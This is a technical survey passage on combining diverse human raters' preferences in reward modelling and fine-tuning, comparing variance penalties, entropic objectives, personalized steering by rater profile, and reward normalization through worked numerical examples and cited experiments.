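The approximation fails when opinion is lopsided and θ is not small. P and S have the same variance, but the dissenting fifth of raters score P far below the rest and S far above. At θ = 1 the approximation gives 2.68 for P and −0.52 for S, while the true entropic values are 2.61 and 2.22. The estimate for S is lower than any rater's score, since nobody scored it below 2. The close match for P is luck, because at θ = 2 the approximation gives −1.24 and the true value is 1.80.

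Hahami and colleagues show the same collapse for ten reward models, eight of which score a response high and two low. They still recommend the variance version when there are few scores. With five scores, the variance estimate already has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms would be worse. This recommendation is reasonable for reward models whose errors are roughly bell-shaped, but less so for human raters. Wang and colleagues found that repeated ratings of the same response often fall into separate clusters instead of varying slightly around a mean.

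Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite sign. If the trainer averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards, as one Bayesian treatment of uncertainty recommends, the resulting score is approximately the mean *plus* σ²/(2β). With β = 1, the exact version of this score ranks S above Q, 7.4 to 5.3. A penalty for variance therefore doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, and the trainer has to decide to guard against bad cases.

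### How the penalty overrides unanimity

A small increase in group i's reward changes the standard-deviation score by w_i · (1 − λ(r_i − mean)/SD) per point. This is the same weight the adversary gives group i. When it is negative, pleasing group i more lowers the response's score. For the variance form, the factor is w_i · (1 − 2λ(r_i − mean)), which is negative for any group whose reward is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

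The penalty causes problems well before R overtakes Q. Suppose Q is improved so that group B's reward rises from 6 to 10 while group A's stays at 5. The mean rises from 5.2 to 6, but the standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 2, so the improved response scores lower than the original at every λ above 0.5. When there are two groups and the happier one makes up a share w of the population, this threshold is √(w/(1 − w)). For a group with 1% of the population, it is only about 0.1, so even a light penalty can lower a response's score because a tiny minority likes it more.

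Unlike a variance-penalized reward, the entropic value is always higher for Q than for R, at every θ, if every group likes Q better. This is because its factor for each group is proportional to w_i · exp(−θr_i), which is always positive.

Financial economists know the problem from choosing investments. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) observes that mean-variance efficiency "does not always prefer more to less", and *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes the same failure for the standard deviation. The usual fix is to ignore part of a high reward whenever doing so raises the score. With a variance penalty of λ = 1, group B's reward for Q counts as 5.625 instead of 6. With this fix, Q scores above 5 at any λ, so it always beats R.

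A drawback of this repair, as *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out, is that outcomes that differ only above the cap become tied. In this example, rewards of (5, 6) and (5, 9) get the same score, so group B's extra satisfaction no longer lowers the score but doesn't raise it either.

### Why λ depends on the reward scale

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by c and the variance by c². If the rewards in the running example were ten times as large, the standard-deviation form would switch responses at the same values of λ, but the variance form would switch at 0.018 and 0.75 instead of 0.18 and 7.5. So a λ tuned on one reward model can be far too strong or too weak for another.

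Hahami and colleagues suggest setting λ = 1/(2β), where β is the KL weight. This has the right units, since rescaling rewards and β together also rescales λ correctly. But the penalty is severe when β is small. At β = 0.04, λ is 12.5 and R beats Q. They note that λ and β serve different purposes and need not be tied.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that normalizing rewards is common practice. Normalizing also changes the meaning of λ. If the trainer rescales each group's rewards over the four responses to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the variance form switches from P to Q at λ = 0.58 and from Q to R at about λ = 61.

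Like multiplying a group's scores, adding a constant to them can change which response wins. If all of group B's scores rise by 10, a change that doesn't show up in comparisons, P has the smallest spread (8 and 11) and wins at every λ.

### Variance-aware fine-tuning

RLHF first used variance penalties to protect against faulty reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and subtracts λ times the variance of their scores from the average. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead subtracts an uncertainty estimate based on one model's predicted distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to measuring disagreement among raters, using the standard deviation across three simulated annotators. One of the three scores deceptive states erratically, so disagreement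 indicates bad feedback by design.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put the variance in a different place. They start from a lower bound on a policy's improvement over the reference, which is the estimated improvement minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The implemented objective multiplies the KL penalty by each response's variance:

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

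The penalty for moving probability toward a response increases with the uncertainty of its reward. In a simulated choice among three options, ordinary optimization did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware version.

The theory needs two corrections. As printed, the lower bound becomes less likely to hold as the penalty grows, but the proof implies the reverse. The proof also requires a penalty weight that grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, which is impractical for text. Banerjee and colleagues also give the optimal policy as π_ref · exp(r/(βσ²)), rescaled, and compare it to the Sharpe ratio of return to risk in finance. This formula is wrong when σ² varies between responses, because the rescaling constant then doesn't separate out. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities in the running example,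 the formula puts all the probability on R, which has no variance. The true optimum is Q 81% of the time, P 11%, S 8% and R never. The experiments optimize the objective directly, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

For each pairing of language model and reward source, the experiment compared 80 policies trained with ordinary PPO and 80 trained with the variance-aware version. GPT-2's rewards came from ten reward models that shared a common base. Rewards for the other two models came from a commercial language model, which was prompted to imagine a diverse population and give a range, between 1 and 100, for how people would judge a text's aesthetic value. A wider range indicated more expected disagreement. The table reports the variance of average reward across training runs and how often a policy did worse than the reference.

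| Policy model | Reward source | Variance, ordinary | Variance, aware | Worse than reference, ordinary | Worse than reference, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 0.076 | 0.012 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.04 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.02 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |
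| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.02 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 24% |

Reliability improved with no statistically significant difference in average reward between the methods. However, these variances measure variation across training runs, not across people. The evaluation took the midpoint of each range as the true reward, so a text that half the imagined population loved and half hated scored the same as one that everyone found mediocre. Responses were also at most 32 tokens long.

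Banerjee and colleagues found that the advantage was smaller when the reward range was narrower. Ordinary training had 4.5 times the variance of variance-aware training on a scale of 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times on a scale of 1 to 10. They attribute this to responses' variances differing less from one another. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is the change of scale itself. Dividing rewards by ten divides variances by a hundred, so relative to reward, the KL penalty becomes ten times weaker in variance-aware training and ten times stronger in ordinary training. These runs adjusted the KL weight automatically, which may have offset some of this effect.

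### RVPO

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) applies the idea of penalizing variance to training with many objectives. An answer that is correct but ignores a safety requirement can have the same average reward as one that does reasonably well on both correctness and safety, and the method is designed to score the second answer higher.

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. RVPO (Reward-Variance Policy Optimization) normalizes each objective's scores across the group, combines each answer's normalized scores Z_j into one number, and uses that number to decide whether to raise or lower the answer's probability. Despite the name, the main version combines the scores using their entropic value, with k in place of θ. The paper compares this with an explicit variance penalty, the mean minus λ times the variance.

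The main test trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met or not. The table below shows average scores over five training runs, measured on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. Each cell gives the best checkpoint's score, then the final checkpoint's.

| Rule for combining criteria | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of normalized scores | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
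| Weighted sum before normalizing | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| Minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
| Entropic, k from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

The entropic version's clearest advantage is that it deteriorates less toward the end of training. The rules perform similarly at their best checkpoints, where the entropic version matches the plain weighted sum at 3B and 7B. The explicit penalty works as well as the entropic version at 7B, where Montero and colleagues chose the settings, but has the lowest final score of any rule at 3B. They point out that the quadratic penalty grows without limit as objectives diverge, whereas the entropic value can't fall below the lowest objective's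 value.

Other results weaken the case for penalizing variance. In a single 7B run, averaging the criteria and weighting each by importance after normalization ended at 0.213, slightly above the entropic version's 0.204 in a comparable run. On a tool-calling task with two objectives, all the methods reached similar accuracy, though RVPO learned the required format faster.

The same arithmetic applies to raters if each Z_j is one rater's normalized reward. When Montero and colleagues made one criterion's marks completely random, that criterion's influence rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the minimum but only 1.2 times under the entropic version. This suggests that a careless rater would also do less damage under the entropic version.

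RVPO's benefit is less likely to carry over to raters. A medical answer can be accurate, complete and clear at once, so pressure on the weakest criterion moves the policy toward an answer that meets all the criteria. Raters may want incompatible things, in which case the same pressure can only move the policy toward a compromise. RVPO also weights every objective equally, so a trainer using groups of raters as the objectives would have to add the population weights.

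### Bland answers and polarizing ones

A penalty on spread treats high and low outliers alike, so it lowers the scores of both answers like P, which some people strongly dislike, and answers like S, which group B loves. Critics can argue that this trains an assistant to give inoffensive answers that nobody likes, and the rise of R and the penalty on S support them. Defenders can reply that the penalty mostly removes answers like P. Which effect dominates depends on λ and on whether the controversial answers in the training data look more like P or like S.

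Zou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from human raters. One method they compared picks the candidate answer with the highest mean reward minus one standard deviation. It estimates the standard deviation by scoring each answer eight times with parts of the reward model randomly switched off. On a 10-point scale, people rated its answers 0.17 points higher than those chosen by mean reward, and its average over the worst tenth of prompts was 0.46 points higher. Disagreement among raters barely changed. In automated tests on the same benchmark, its answers were no shorter. If the answers were blander, the raters, who mostly agreed with one another, didn't penalize them for it. Neither this test nor those of RVPO and variance-aware fine-tuning measured blandness directly, for instance by checking whether answers became more alike or took fewer positions.

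Research on ranking social media content has looked at the question more directly. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) simulates recommendations for romance lovers and thriller lovers, and finds that the two groups' recommendations grow more alike as the limit on polarization tightens. Replacing the strict limit with a small penalty preserves more of the personalization. *Bridging Systems* (2023) warns that rewarding content for approval from diverse groups may encourage shallow material such as cat memes. But in a survey reported in *Birdwatch* (2022), people of different political affiliations found explanatory notes on Twitter posts more helpful when the notes were chosen by an algorithm that looked for agreement across viewpoints than when they were chosen by a baseline. Selecting for agreement can therefore also produce useful content, at least when the task is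 to correct a misleading post.

A trainer can also ignore controversial answers instead of penalizing them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes this for training with two AI judges. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a threshold, the method replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group, so the update neither rewards nor punishes it. In the running example, a threshold of three points would exclude P and S, and the policy would learn only that Q is better than R.

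## Steering the assistant by a chosen rater profile

Most of the objectives so far select one policy for everyone, and they differ in which raters should give up reward in the compromise. An assistant that has information about the user may not need a compromise. As in the setup of Ramesh and colleagues, it can give P to group A and S to group B. The population average is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2, compared with 6.6 for the best single response. The worst-off group gets 8, compared with 5.4 under maxmin. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that assistants with user accounts can already draw on custom instructions, settings and memory.

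### Three ways to use a profile

One way to steer the assistant is to train a policy that takes the rater profile z as an input along with the prompt. The usual closed-form solution then applies to each profile separately, with r(x, y, z) as the reward. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives P to group A 93% of the time and S to group B 95% of the time, for a population average of 8.0. Each group's policy depends only on differences between that group's own scores. Adding 10 to all of group B's rewards therefore has no effect here, though it can change the result under maxmin or a variance penalty.

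A second way to steer the assistant is to rerank responses sampled from an unchanged policy, as DARC does, but using the profile's reward. Guided decoding is a finer-grained version in which the reward influences the choice of each next word or phrase. A new profile requires no new policy training, but every answer takes more computation, and the system can only choose from what the policy produces. If the policy is equally likely to produce each of the four responses, eight samples include S 90% of the time. A policy trained on the average reward with β = 1 produces S only 3% of the time, so eight samples include it 22% of the time. With β = 0.1, S practically never appears.

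The third way is to keep several trained policies and choose one for each user, or sample among them. This takes more storage, and users whose preferences match none of the policies get one that suits them poorly.

### When the profile is wrong

Suppose the assistant mistakes a person's group with probability e. A misidentified member of group A gets S, worth 2, and a misidentified member of group B gets P, worth 1. The population average is

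(1 − e) · 8.2 + e · (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 8.2 − 6.4e.

At e = 25% this equals 6.6, so the advantage over giving everyone P is gone.

With steering at error rate e, Group A averages 8 − 6e, so any errors leave it worse off than the 8 it would get if everyone got P. Group B averages 9 − 8e, which is more than the 1 it gets from P at any error rate below 100%. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group would therefore keep steering at error rates well beyond 25%. Both groups do better than under maxmin until e reaches about 44%.

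The 25% threshold also assumes that the assistant treats its guess as certain. At a 25% error rate, only 43% of the people it labels as group B belong there. For the people labeled B, P and S are each worth 5.0 on average and Q is worth 5.4. Giving them all Q raises the population average to 6.75. The best plan for people labeled B is S when the error rate is below 20%, Q between 20% and 29%, and P above 29%.

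Mistakes about group A lower the average more because the group is larger. With error rates e_A and e_B for the two groups, the average is 8.2 − 4.8e_A − 1.6e_B. An assistant that gives S only to people it is sure belong to group B averages at least 6.6, but all of its mistakes affect group B, the minority.

### From juries to inferred profiles

Some decisions can't vary with the user, such as whether a forum removes a comment for everyone. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person responsible for such a decision state whose judgment should count. They specify a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups, and the system predicts how that jury would rule.

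Much like a film recommender, the system learns numerical representations of comments, individual raters and the groups they belong to, and combines them to predict how each rater would score a new comment. It then draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and returns the median of those averages.

A jury is thus an average-reward objective with openly chosen weights. In the running example, a jury of twelve picks P if four members come from group B, and Q if five do.

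Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 raters. They asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analyzed sixteen of these juries. Compared with the dataset's raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, the juries' decisions about whether a comment was toxic differed from a standard classifier's for 13.6% of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time on those comments, compared with 37% on the rest.

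The jury model's average error in predicting the selected jurors' scores was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. It also better predicted the average score of the dataset's ordinary raters (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), so some of the changed decisions may reflect better prediction rather than a different jury.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, in effect make the user the only juror. The encoder in their method, VPL, turns a few of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution q over a short vector z, and the reward model scores responses using a z drawn from it. Training maximizes

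E_{z∼q}[log P(the person's choices | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the profile helps predict what the person chooses. The second keeps each person's distribution close to a shared prior p(z). The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but don't have to include demographic information.

Poddar and colleagues found that learned rewards had very different scales for different profiles, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. They replaced each response's reward with the probability that a person with that profile would prefer the response to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. This score, the Borda count for a single person, keeps the person's ranking of responses but shrinks large differences in reward.

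Policies were trained only for simulated navigation and robot tasks, such as putting a bowl where a particular user wants it. In these tasks, policies given user profiles succeeded more often than policies trained on pooled rewards. Choosing the most informative questions also halved the number each user had to answer.

The language experiments tested reward models but not policies. Each simulated user judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two users and Llama 2 7B, VPL predicted 76% of choices correctly and the pooled model 47%. With four users and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61% and 53%. These tests favor personalization because the researchers removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, and a pooled model can do little better than chance on the rest.

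VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers flipped 25% of the answers used to infer the profile. At 50%, the two performed equally well. Wrong answers do less damage than wrong profiles because each profile is based on several answers. If each of seven answers has a 25% chance of pointing to the wrong group, most of them will do so only 7% of the time.

### Serving overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once. A 70-year-old woman who is a coffee expert falls into at least three, and policies trained separately for each could recommend three different coffees. Training a policy for every combination of groups avoids the conflict, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with very little data.

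Brodkey and colleagues address this with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which needs only one comparison from each user. It considers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. GLHF keeps a weight and a set of probabilities over the responses for each group, and each user gets a weighted mixture of their groups' probabilities. After each comparison, it makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely in every group the user belongs to. It also adjusts each group's weight according to whether that group's probabilities would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all training rounds.

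With enough comparisons, no group would on average prefer any fixed set of response probabilities to the assistant's responses by more than a small margin, and this holds for all groups at once. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this also limits each group's distortion, defined here as the welfare of the group's best fixed policy divided by the welfare it gets from the learned one. For rewards between 0 and 1 and steepness η, the limit approaches (η/2) · (e^η + 1)/(e^η − 1), or 1.08 for η = 1 and 2.07 for η = 4. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimizes for a policy that no rival beats in pairwise votes, has the same limit for the whole population but no limit for individual groups. If a group's members share a favorite response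 that the KL limit allows, GLHF's distortion for that group approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the general limit.

The main experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured welfare with the ratings of people left out of training. The six overlapping groups were everyone, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. A second experiment used ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing sixteen personas. Average worst-group distortion was as follows:

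| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 78% of the welfare its best fixed policy would have provided. With GLHF, it got about 93%. Choosing at random came close to GLHF for the coffees, at about 89%. Training one policy for everyone raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random choice did. Random choice did badly in the second experiment partly because two of the six answers were false.

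The theory does not account for these figures, because the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, which makes the guaranteed limit infinite. The advantage remained when choices were noisier (1.09 against 1.27 for Nash learning on the coffee data at η = 4). The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample of the data, and the system always had each person's correct groups. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than generating text.

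### Learning from anonymous feedback

Many datasets don't record who made each comparison. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) introduces P3L (Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning), a method that uses such data to learn how people's preferences vary, then asks each new user a few questions to find out where their preferences fall within that variation.

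An encoder turns each recorded behavior, such as a robot's movements, into a vector φ. For every comparison, P3L subtracts the rejected behavior's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. P3L keeps each direction w_i and its opposite, because one person may want more of what another wants less of.

A new user then compares some pairs of behaviors. P3L gives each direction a weight proportional to the exponential of its average log-likelihood on the user's choices, and uses the weighted sum of directions to score behaviors. If a direction doesn't matter to the user, it and its opposite get about the same weight and cancel out. P3L then trains a policy on the resulting reward, so each new user requires another round of reinforcement learning as well as a new profile.

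Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated control tasks, with no language models. Each simulated user cared about one objective. One version of P3L used anonymous data, and the other used data that identified who made each comparison, as VPL does. The table gives each method's accuracy in predicting new users' choices and the score of the resulting policies, which for the kitchen tasks is the success rate. Where the researchers tried two policy-training methods for VPL, the table shows the better result.

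| Task | Accuracy: VPL | Anonymous P3L | P3L with identities | Policy: VPL | Anonymous P3L | P3L with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 67% | 79% | 85% | 8.4 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Robot reaching | 52% | 94% | 93% | 20.4 | 28.6 | 31.7 |
| Humanoid movement | 75% | 78% | 88% | −46 | −39 | −11 |
| Kitchen, 2 objectives | 50% | 90% | 100% | 36% | 33% | 83% |
| Kitchen, 3 objectives | 51% | 83% | 84% | 13% | 24% | 80% |
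| Kitchen, 4 objectives | 52% | 72% | 78% | 10% | 5% | 66% |

P3L predicted choices better than VPL on every task, but anonymous P3L's policies were not consistently better than VPL's. In the two-objective kitchen, its reward model predicted 90% of choices and its policy succeeded 33% of the time. VPL predicted no better than chance, yet its policy succeeded slightly more often. The highway and humanoid policy scores varied too much to separate the methods. Accurate prediction of a user's choices is therefore weak evidence that a policy will serve the user well. This limits what VPL's language results show, because they measure only prediction.

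VPL's accuracy was near chance on several tasks, so it seems to have hardly worked in this setting. Kalra and colleagues report that its encoder sometimes collapsed, so its profiles carried little information about the user. They also found that P3L trained 29 to about 2,500 times faster than VPL.

### A few rewards that reproduce the split

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also work without rater identities, but they look for a small set of complete reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favor one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. A trainer can then fine-tune a separate policy on each reward.

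In the running example, if people always choose the response they like better, the two groups' own rewards with weights of 80% and 20% are perfectly calibrated. But so is a set with these three rankings:

- P, Q, R, S, with weight 60%
- Q, R, P, S, with weight 20%
- S, P, Q, R, with weight 20%

Both sets predict that 80% of people prefer P to each of the other responses, that everyone prefers Q to R, and that 80% prefer Q and R to S. In the second set, however, nobody ranks P last and 20% of people like Q best. Comparisons that don't record who made them can't show which set describes the real population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and settle for any set that reproduces these percentages.

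The number of rewards needed for an average squared error of ε provably grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so the method builds an approximate set one reward at a time. It fits the first reward to the observed vote shares, then repeatedly fits another to the remaining errors and readjusts all the weights.

On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards reproduced the splits in raters' votes better than any single ranking could, and the gains leveled off at around six rewards. A single ranking is a fairly weak baseline because it predicts a unanimous vote on every pair, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a divided vote. On MultiPref, the rewards ranked the same responses differently, with correlations between rankings ranging from −0.33 to 0.69. The researchers used these rankings in place of fine-tuned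 policies.

The system can select the policy that fits the user, show answers from several policies (or merge them into one), or sample a policy in proportion to its weight. In the running example, sampling gives everyone P 80% of the time and S 20% of the time. Group A then averages 6.8 and group B 2.6, for a population average of 6.0, which is lower than always giving P. Sampling is better suited to tasks like story writing, where variety is valuable in itself. Showing both P and S lets users pick their favorite without a profile, but they have to read two answers.

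### Choosing the objective after training

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an economic argument for waiting to choose an objective. Suppose each response is scored on several criteria, and weights w combine the scores into one reward. A policy trained on w with a small KL penalty almost always produces the best response for w. A user with different weights may prefer a response that the policy has nearly stopped producing. A system that keeps all the responses available and selects one after learning the user's weights will serve that user better. If we treat the groups as criteria, a policy trained only for group A gives group B a reward of 1, while selecting afterwards gives it 9.

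The comparison favors late selection because it assumes that the system knows the user's weights and can search every possible response with unlimited compute. Gans accepts that training on the objective is better when the objective is stable or when drawing many samples takes too much compute. The theorem also doesn't count against a policy that takes the profile as an input, since such a policy isn't committed to one set of weights. When a trainer must build in a single objective, Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty, which keeps more alternatives available.

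### Stereotypes, existing views and other people

Steering by group can mean treating people as stereotypes. Halpern and colleagues note that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. If groups A and B are defined by shared tastes, a demographic label that predicts taste 75% of the time is a profile with e = 25%. Telling a language model to adopt a persona has a similar problem, because the answers are often inconsistent or overly stereotyped.

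Gordon and colleagues model individuals so that no group appears to have a single opinion. This helps, but a model with little data about someone will rely on people who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues warn that this could erase unusual views, including those of people who belong to several minorities, while giving operators false confidence that those views have counted. In their test, their model's average error was 0.62 for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters, a much smaller gap than the one between the standard classifier's errors of 0.83 and 1.12. Small combinations of groups have less data, and the dataset included only 54 conservative Hispanic men.

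A second objection is that steering reinforces what users already believe. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) sets out the benefits and risks of personalized language models, and Halpern and colleagues cite it on the dangers of entrenched biases, echo chambers and polarization. Steering optimizes for the user's predicted approval, so the rater who gave 9 out of 10 to the polemic about the ATF would presumably get more polemics. Supporters of steering can answer that a single policy also has a slant, which it imposes on everyone. Deciding between these positions would require measuring how users' views change over time, but the experiments above measured only predictions and rewards.

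The objection about people other than the user seems the most serious, because better profiles don't help with it. The 8.2 figure includes only what users get from their own answers. If each use of S harmed other people by more than 8 points in total, steering would do worse overall than giving everyone P, even with perfect profiles. In the stop-sign example, an assistant steered by the profile of a rater who cares only about helpfulness would give the harmful answer. A user who wanted such answers could also answer the profile questions misleadingly. Jury learning is less exposed to this problem because the operator can give jury seats to the people a comment targets as well as to those who want to post it.

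### Limits on steering

*Personalisation within bounds* proposes governing personalized models through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. Other proposals build limits into the method.

Halpern and colleagues keep the number of rewards small partly for this reason, so that users choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of each getting a fully tailored assistant. They also propose removing any reward whose rate of disagreement with the population is far above the lowest achievable rate. This protects against extreme views but can also remove ordinary minority ones. In the running example, group A's reward ranks a random pair of responses differently from a randomly chosen person 17% of the time, and group B's does so 67% of the time. A rule that removed any reward with more than three times the lowest achievable rate would remove group B's, leaving one policy for everyone.

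Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a steered answer on highly contested subjects, but they caution that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make an assistant less useful. Poddar and colleagues suggest that an assistant could decline to answer when it can't resolve its uncertainty about the user's preferences, but they did not test this.

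GLHF limits how far any user's policy can move from the reference policy. With four equally likely responses and the limit used in the coffee experiment, the probability of a user's favorite response can rise from 25% to at most about 73%. The limit prevents complete specialization, but it applies to harmless and harmful favorites alike.

A more targeted limit is to apply a shared filter first and steer only among the responses that pass. Gans similarly recommends having one model estimate the probability that a response is acceptable while the operator sets the threshold separately. The operator can then tighten the threshold without retraining the policy. If the filter removed S in the running example, group B would get Q instead. The population average would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, so steering would keep 1.0 point of its 1.6-point advantage over giving everyone P.

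## Whether the rewards of different raters can be compared

An assistant can choose each user's favorite response by comparing only that user's rewards, but to choose one response for everyone, it has to weigh different users' rewards against each other. In the running example, we have assumed so far that a point of reward means the same thing for group A as for group B. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses, which don't show whether this is true.

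### What comparisons leave open

Suppose rater i follows a Bradley-Terry model with a personal steepness η_i:

P(y beats y′) = σ(η_i · [r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′)]).

As with a single reward model, a rater's choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine the rater's zero point. They can determine the scale only if the trainer knows how noisy the rater's choices are at a given difference in reward. If a rater's rewards are tripled and the choice probabilities rise a third as steeply with the difference, the probability of each choice stays the same.

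Most trainers set η to 1 for everyone, which in effect measures each rater's rewards in units of that rater's noise. For example, a careful rater with η = 3 and a careless one with η = 1 might each gain one point from getting Q instead of P. A reward model fitted with η = 1 for both learns a gap of three points for the careful rater and one point for the careless one. Averaging these rewards then gives the careful rater three times the weight.

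If a rater's choices have no noise, they depend only on the order of the rater's rewards, so even the relative sizes of the gaps between those rewards are unknown. For example, rewards of 1, 6, 4 and 9 for P, Q, R and S produce the same choices as rewards of 1, 8, 2 and 100.

### How each objective reacts

The table shows which single response each rule picks, without a KL penalty, after two changes to group B's rewards that comparisons might not reveal.

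| Rule | Original rewards | B's rewards plus 10 | B's rewards times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | P | P | Q |
| Minimum | Q | P | Q |
| Entropic value, θ = 1 | Q | P | Q |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | Q | P | P |
| Nash welfare, equal group weights | Q | P | Q |
| Minimax regret | Q | Q | S |
| Minimax regret, as a share of each group's range | Q | Q | Q |
| Each group's own favorite | P for A, S for B | P for A, S for B | P for A, S for B |

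Adding 10 to group B's rewards does not change which option has the highest average, but it gives P the highest minimum, as in Shirali and colleagues' argument for the average. P also becomes the best option under the entropic value, Nash welfare and the standard-deviation penalty.

Tripling group B's rewards has the same effect on the average as raising its population weight from 20% to 43%. Q then averages 7.6 and P averages 7.0. Q has the highest average for any multiplier between 2.4 and 4, and S has the highest above 4.

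The minimum happens to still pick Q after the tripling, but it would pick S if group B's rewards shrank to 30% of their original size. If a maxmin policy can mix responses, the tripling raises P's share from 12.5% to 72% and lowers group B's average reward, measured on its original scale, from 5.4 to 2.4. A group with inflated rewards therefore gains influence over the average but can lose out under maxmin, because it looks better served than it is.

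Nash welfare multiplies the groups' rewards together, so tripling one group's rewards multiplies every product by the same factor and doesn't change how policies rank. However, it needs a meaningful zero for each group's rewards. Regret is a difference between two rewards of the same group, so it doesn't depend on the zero point, but it does depend on the scale. Dividing each group's regret by the gap between the rewards of its best and worst responses removes that dependence too.

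When the policy is steered by profile, neither change affects which response it favors for each group. With a KL penalty, though, the scale of a user's reward affects how far the policy moves toward that user's favorite response.

### What normalization assumes

Trainers often normalize each group's rewards before combining them. One common method sets a group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1, which removes the unknown zero point and scale. It also assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. Group C, whose scores span 0.3 points, would have as much influence as group A, whose scores span 6.

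The result also depends on which responses the trainer includes. In the running example, P has the highest normalized average (0.80, against 0.53 for Q). If the trainer adds a response that group A scores at −22 and group B at 5, Q comes first, with 0.85 against 0.80 for P, even though nobody would choose the added response. It widens group A's range from 6 to 30 points, which shrinks the normalized difference between P and Q for that group. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range has the same weakness.

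Another method subtracts the average reward that each group gets from the reference policy, so that zero means "no better than before training." This is reasonable if the reference policy serves all groups equally well. Suppose instead that it already favors group A, producing P 70% of the time and the others 10% each. Group A's average is then 6.7 and group B's is 2.6. After subtracting these averages, P gives group A +1.3 and group B −1.6, while Q gives them −1.7 and +3.4. Maximizing the minimum now selects P, because the normalization treats group B's existing disadvantage as fair.

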